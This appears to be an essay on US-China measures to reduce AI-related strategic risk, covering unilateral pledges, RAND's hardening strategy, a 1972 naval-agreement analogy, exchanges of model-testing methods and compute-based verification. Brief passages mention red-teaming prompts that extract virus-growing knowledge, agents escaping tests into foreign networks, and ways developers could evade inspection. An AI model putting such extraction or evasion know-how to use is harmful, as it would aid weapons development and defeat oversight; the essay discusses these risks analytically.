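In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destroying satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles, and asked for nothing in return. More than 30 countries later made the same promise, though China and Russia did not. Other countries can tell whether the United States is keeping its promise, because a destroyed satellite leaves debris that radars can track.

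A government could publish limits on AI in the same way. Mazarr, who works at RAND, wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes to hold them back, and suggests that Washington make this its doctrine. He doesn't expect the promise to achieve much by itself, but he would build other measures on it. Beijing could confirm only that no attack had happened so far, which would do little to reassure a leader who feared a future one. The pledge might have more effect in Washington, where an official who wanted to plan strikes on Chinese data centres would first have to argue for changing the doctrine.

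A gesture is easier to believe if it requires a sacrifice and the other side can examine it. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests that the US government pay to fix flaws in open-source software on a large scale. Chinese hospitals and banks would benefit because they run much of the same software, and Chinese engineers could inspect every fix. American hackers would lose some of their ways into Chinese networks. Beijing would still wonder which flaws the Americans had found and kept secret.

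### RAND's plan for riding out the race

The most developed plan that one country could carry out alone relies on protection. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of getting there first. Under their strategy, which aims neither to slow AI down nor to win the race, the United States would make its AI industry hard to cripple and get better at quickly countering new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them.

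The name comes from nuclear planning. A country that could "ride out" a nuclear attack had forces that could survive it, so its leader did not have to fire back at once. The United States lacked that assurance in the 1950s. RAND researchers warned that Soviet bombers, and the long-range missiles the researchers expected by about 1960, could destroy the American forces able to hit the Soviet Union. Vulnerable forces increase the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described, because their owner may use them rather than risk losing them.

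By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had put many of their missiles in hardened underground silos and on submarines, so neither could expect to disarm the other. Mueller explains in *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast interview, that crises became less intense. Frelinger, who began his career at RAND as a nuclear analyst, says in the same interview that the system became more forgiving of errors and that "time is an asset".

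Frelinger and Mueller compare the AI race to running unmapped rapids. The crew can't set the speed of the river or see past the next boulder, so it concentrates on keeping the boat upright. They think governments have similarly limited control over AI, and they expect a long transition in which AI advances faster in some fields than in others.

Mueller lists the main kinds of protection in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. A country can intercept attacks, hide or disguise its sites, harden them, and keep spare capacity, some of it in allied countries, so that no single loss stops everything. Hardening takes different forms for a building that might be hit by a missile, software that might be hacked and a researcher who might be kidnapped.

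Better protection against attack would give a frightened government less reason to strike first. In the earlier invented example, striking first did a government 40 units of harm and being attacked while it waited did 100, so it should strike if it put the chance of an attack above 40%. If hardening cut the harm from an attack to 50, that threshold would rise to 80%, and the unexplained intrusion that raised its estimate to 49% would no longer be enough to make it strike.

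Mueller identifies several weaknesses in relying on defence. Many cyberattacks are cheap, so attackers have little reason not to try them, even with a tiny chance of success. Attackers can also target whatever remains unprotected. Most of the cost of defence comes at the start and falls on private companies, which may refuse to slow their work for a threat they don't believe in. Mueller would therefore add better ways of tracing covert attacks, which he considers useful under any strategy.

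Hardening also does nothing to ease the fear that drives the race. Soviet leaders in 1970 felt safer partly because their own missiles could survive an attack, but fortifying an American data centre would leave a Chinese leader just as worried about the AI inside it. If Fearon is right that no AI could reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, China's missiles already give its leaders most of the reassurance that matters. An anonymous critique, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), warns that Beijing might even take the fortifications as a sign that Washington was preparing for a confrontation.

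The same critic says that RAND's plan calls for a new agency to develop countermeasures and a national intelligence centre for AI, and asks how officials who can't tell when a rival is close to AGI would spot its dangerous applications. This objection is fairly weak, because an army has to build, test and practise with a new weapon, which leaves more traces than training a model. The critic's point about self-improving AI is stronger. If one country's AI improved so fast that every countermeasure came too late, its rival could ride out the transition and still end up helpless. Rideout is a sensible strategy if AI's military effects arrive over years, as Rideout's designers expect.

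Hardening also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which requires each side's data centres to stay exposed. A government can't fully pursue both, and hardening has the advantage of not requiring anyone to attack.

### What two navies agreed in 1972

Rules of conduct need an agreement, but they can work between enemies if each side can see the other's breaches. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and pilots flew mock attacks on the other side's ships. In May 1967, an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in 1970. The US Navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

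The agreement covered behaviour but did not limit how many ships each side had or where they sailed. The AI rules in this table illustrate what a similar agreement might contain.

| Rule in the 1972 agreement | Comparable rule for AI | What the other side could see |
|---|---|---|
| Ships stay clear of the other navy's formations | Unmanned ships and aircraft do the same | Radar tracks |
| No mock attacks on ships, and no aerobatics over them | Drone swarms fly no mock attacks | Radar and video |
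| Ships signal what they are about to do when close together | AI agents name their owner when using foreign systems | Server logs |
| Three to five days' warning of activity that endangers ships or aircraft | Warning before tests of agents that might reach foreign networks | Little, unless an agent escapes |

Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships. The Americans refused, and the two sides agreed instead that ships should act prudently and keep a safe distance. They also arranged to exchange information about collisions through naval attachés and to meet every year to review the agreement. Naval officers ran those meetings with little publicity, and they mostly continued through the disputes of the 1980s.

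Within a few years of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American officers reported far fewer dangerous encounters. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, well over 100 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision. The agreement had gaps, though. It did not cover submerged submarines, and in 1984 a Soviet one collided with the carrier Kitty Hawk. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

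The naval agreement worked because each side could see the other break the rules. Neither it nor the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature the same spring, in April 1972, gave anyone the job of checking compliance. But a captain who broke the naval rules did so in front of the other side's cameras, while the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years, with no routine inspections to expose it. A rule against sending AI agents into foreign networks would be more like the naval agreement, since the victim may find traces of the intrusion. A ban on training certain models would be more like the convention, because a company could break it in secret.

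Washington and Beijing adopted similar but non-binding rules for military encounters in 2014, with worse results. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officers reported that these interceptions fell sharply after Biden and Xi met that November, so relations between the leaders may have mattered more than the rules. The Americans and Soviets both wanted their fleets to be free to sail the high seas, while Beijing may want encounters near China to stay risky. Rules of conduct may suit AI accidents better, because neither government gains if a stray AI agent shuts down a hospital.

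### Comparing ways of testing models

Exchanging methods for testing AI models takes cooperation, but neither side has to believe the other's promises. Each learns how the other tests models for dangerous abilities and adopts whatever works. American officials did something similar in the early 1960s, when they spoke openly about the locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit its own.

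In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Singer (2026) argues that the two governments should start with tests for extreme risks. Testing is still immature, with few common standards in either country, and models change after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities. The two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness.

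Singer thinks China now takes these risks more seriously than it did at Geneva in 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled Anthropic's. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it concerns one laboratory and officials will lead the talks.

Tests can also help attackers. A prompt that makes a model reveal how to grow a dangerous virus helps its developer see what to fix, but a criminal could use it too. Singer would therefore withhold the methods testers use to extract sensitive information, and any specialist knowledge, for instance in biology, that would make a model more dangerous. He wants companies to help officials decide what to withhold, and officials to remember that companies have their own interests.

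*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026), a Brookings commentary, proposes a still more modest format. Experts from both countries would meet often to describe how they find and reduce a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and unreliable software in critical infrastructure. Each side would then act as it saw fit, without trading concessions. The commentary treats the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model, because each leader kept humans in control for his own reasons and neither made this depend on the other.

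They also recommend that both sides pair senior officials with specialists, because at Geneva the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted towards trade. They would keep chip controls off the agenda, and they warn Washington against using the talks to make China restrict its open-weight models, which Beijing would see as an attempt to hold back its AI industry.

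The two sides would not gain equally. American testers can already download most leading Chinese models and test them without permission, as the government's testing centre did with DeepSeek's. Chinese testers can't do this with the strongest American models, and MacCarthy and Schonander agree with the consultant Paul Triolo that giving China access is politically impossible. Beijing would learn about American testing methods but still couldn't check the results for the models it fears most.

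### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

If the two governments agreed to limit what their companies build, each would need to catch cheating. Brundage and Werner think the governments would probably track computing power, which is easier to count than ideas or data.

Suppose a rule required declaring any training run of more than 100 trillion trillion calculations (10²⁶), the threshold in California's AI safety law. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about a thousand trillion of these calculations a second, and perhaps a third of that in practice. A company with 100,000 of these chips would finish a run of that size in about five weeks, using roughly 150 megawatts of electricity. With 760 chips, about as many as a Chinese-owned company can rent at one data centre before the November chip rule applies, the same run would take more than 12 years.

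A company can't easily hide a very large training run in a small building. Satellites can photograph a big data centre, its cooling equipment and its power lines. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and their owners know how many they have made. Inspectors would still miss smuggled chips, and they would need Chinese help to count the chips China makes for itself.

Nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is doing, because the same machines can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution. Chips would record occasional fingerprints of the model during training. The developer would later explain how it had got from one fingerprint to the next, and inspectors would repeat a few of those stretches of training to check the result. A false account would be hard to match to the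 fingerprints.

However, inspectors would need the model, its code and its data to repeat the training, and these are the secrets the developer most wants to protect. A sealed computer could do the comparison without revealing them, but each government would have to be sure that the other had not built a backdoor into it.

Other activities would escape almost any inspection. A developer could copy a model before deleting it, make an existing model more dangerous with a little extra training, or use a civilian model to plan a military operation. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so a fixed computing threshold would catch fewer and fewer dangerous models. Brundage and Werner point out that DeepSeek's R1 outperformed several leading American models with a fraction of their computing power.

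Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that checking compliance fails mainly because of what inspectors would learn. Some military technologies, such as warships, are easy to tell from their civilian counterparts, so inspectors don't have to look very closely. Military and civilian nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but they sit in a few special facilities, and an inspector in a nuclear power plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. Military and civilian AI look alike, and AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspection close enough to catch cheating would expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control and think it would stop an AI version of the international nuclear inspectorate from working, however good relations were.

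They would instead have the leading AI states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI distinct from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in all military systems, run them on separate hardware, or keep them on networks not connected to civilian ones. A government could then see more of its rival's military AI without inspecting everything else. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles and space launchers in similar ways, but by the 1970s they were putting missiles in remote underground silos and leaving launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

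The comparison is imperfect because armies buried their missiles to protect them and would have done so without any agreement, whereas a watermark gives its owner no military advantage. A cheating government could leave the watermark off, so it would identify only the systems of honest states, and an unmarked system could still be military.

The rivals could rehearse an inspection to find out how much inspectors would learn. Brundage and Werner recommend following the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, held when American and Soviet scientists disagreed about how to measure underground nuclear tests. Each government let the other's scientists bring their instruments to a nuclear explosion at its own test site. Two treaties limiting the size of such explosions, signed in the 1970s, came into force in 1990. In an AI version, each side could train an unimportant model, agreed on in advance,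 while the other's inspectors tried out their methods. If the inspectors learned little beyond what the rule required, Vaynman and Volpe would look too pessimistic.

### Do talks help or backfire?

The dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in September has no verification or enforcement, and War on the Rocks suggests judging it as a confidence-building measure. American politicians disagree about it, but not along party lines. According to Semafor, Republican Senator James Lankford supports talks, and Democratic Senator Andy Kim, a former diplomat, is open to them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, fears theft.

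Sceptics have reason to doubt China's promises. After Xi and Obama agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking, security researchers saw fewer Chinese break-ins at American companies, but the decline had started about a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken it. China also bought less than 60% of the American goods and services it had promised to buy under the 2020 trade deal, though the pandemic was partly to blame. Chinese officials could reply that the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which China had helped to negotiate and which inspectors said Iran was keeping. This record is a good argument against unverified limits, but a weaker one against exchanges on testing, where neither side promises to do anything.

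Another fear is that talks would slow only the United States. An American company that broke an agreed limit would face journalists, courts and its own employees, while a Chinese company could cheat more quietly. This is a serious objection to a pause in training, since the side that complied would fall behind. But it does not apply yet, because the two governments have not agreed to any limit on development.

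Beijing might also drag out the talks to gain time. That would work if Washington delayed new chip controls to keep the talks going, but in November the Commerce Department went ahead with its rule on rented chips.

Some former American officials defend the talks for what Washington would learn, though sceptics worry most about what Chinese officials would learn. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", and that without access to Chinese work the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Both sides can gain if what they learn replaces worst-case guesses with more accurate ones. But Chinese officials who read her remark about exploiting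 vulnerabilities would have good reason to send delegates who say very little.

RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) offers an argument less likely to alarm Beijing. Neither country alone can manage the risk that terrorists will use advanced AI to develop weapons, or that autonomous agents will set off a crisis, so each has a selfish reason to help the other prevent both. This is the strongest case for limited talks because it holds even if both governments expect to remain rivals.

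Chinese officials complain in turn that Washington talks about safety while trying to keep China behind. The November rule came six days after Bessent described the new dialogue in New York. Some American proposals also fit the complaint. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would probably put some constraints on China's AI development and only "modest" ones on American AI. He also wants tighter chip controls to keep the American lead as large as possible.

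MacCarthy and Schonander propose discussing safety in one forum and chips in another, which suits Washington. Singer also rejects any trade of chips for safety commitments. But if China can't raise chips in the new dialogue, it has less reason to send senior officials.
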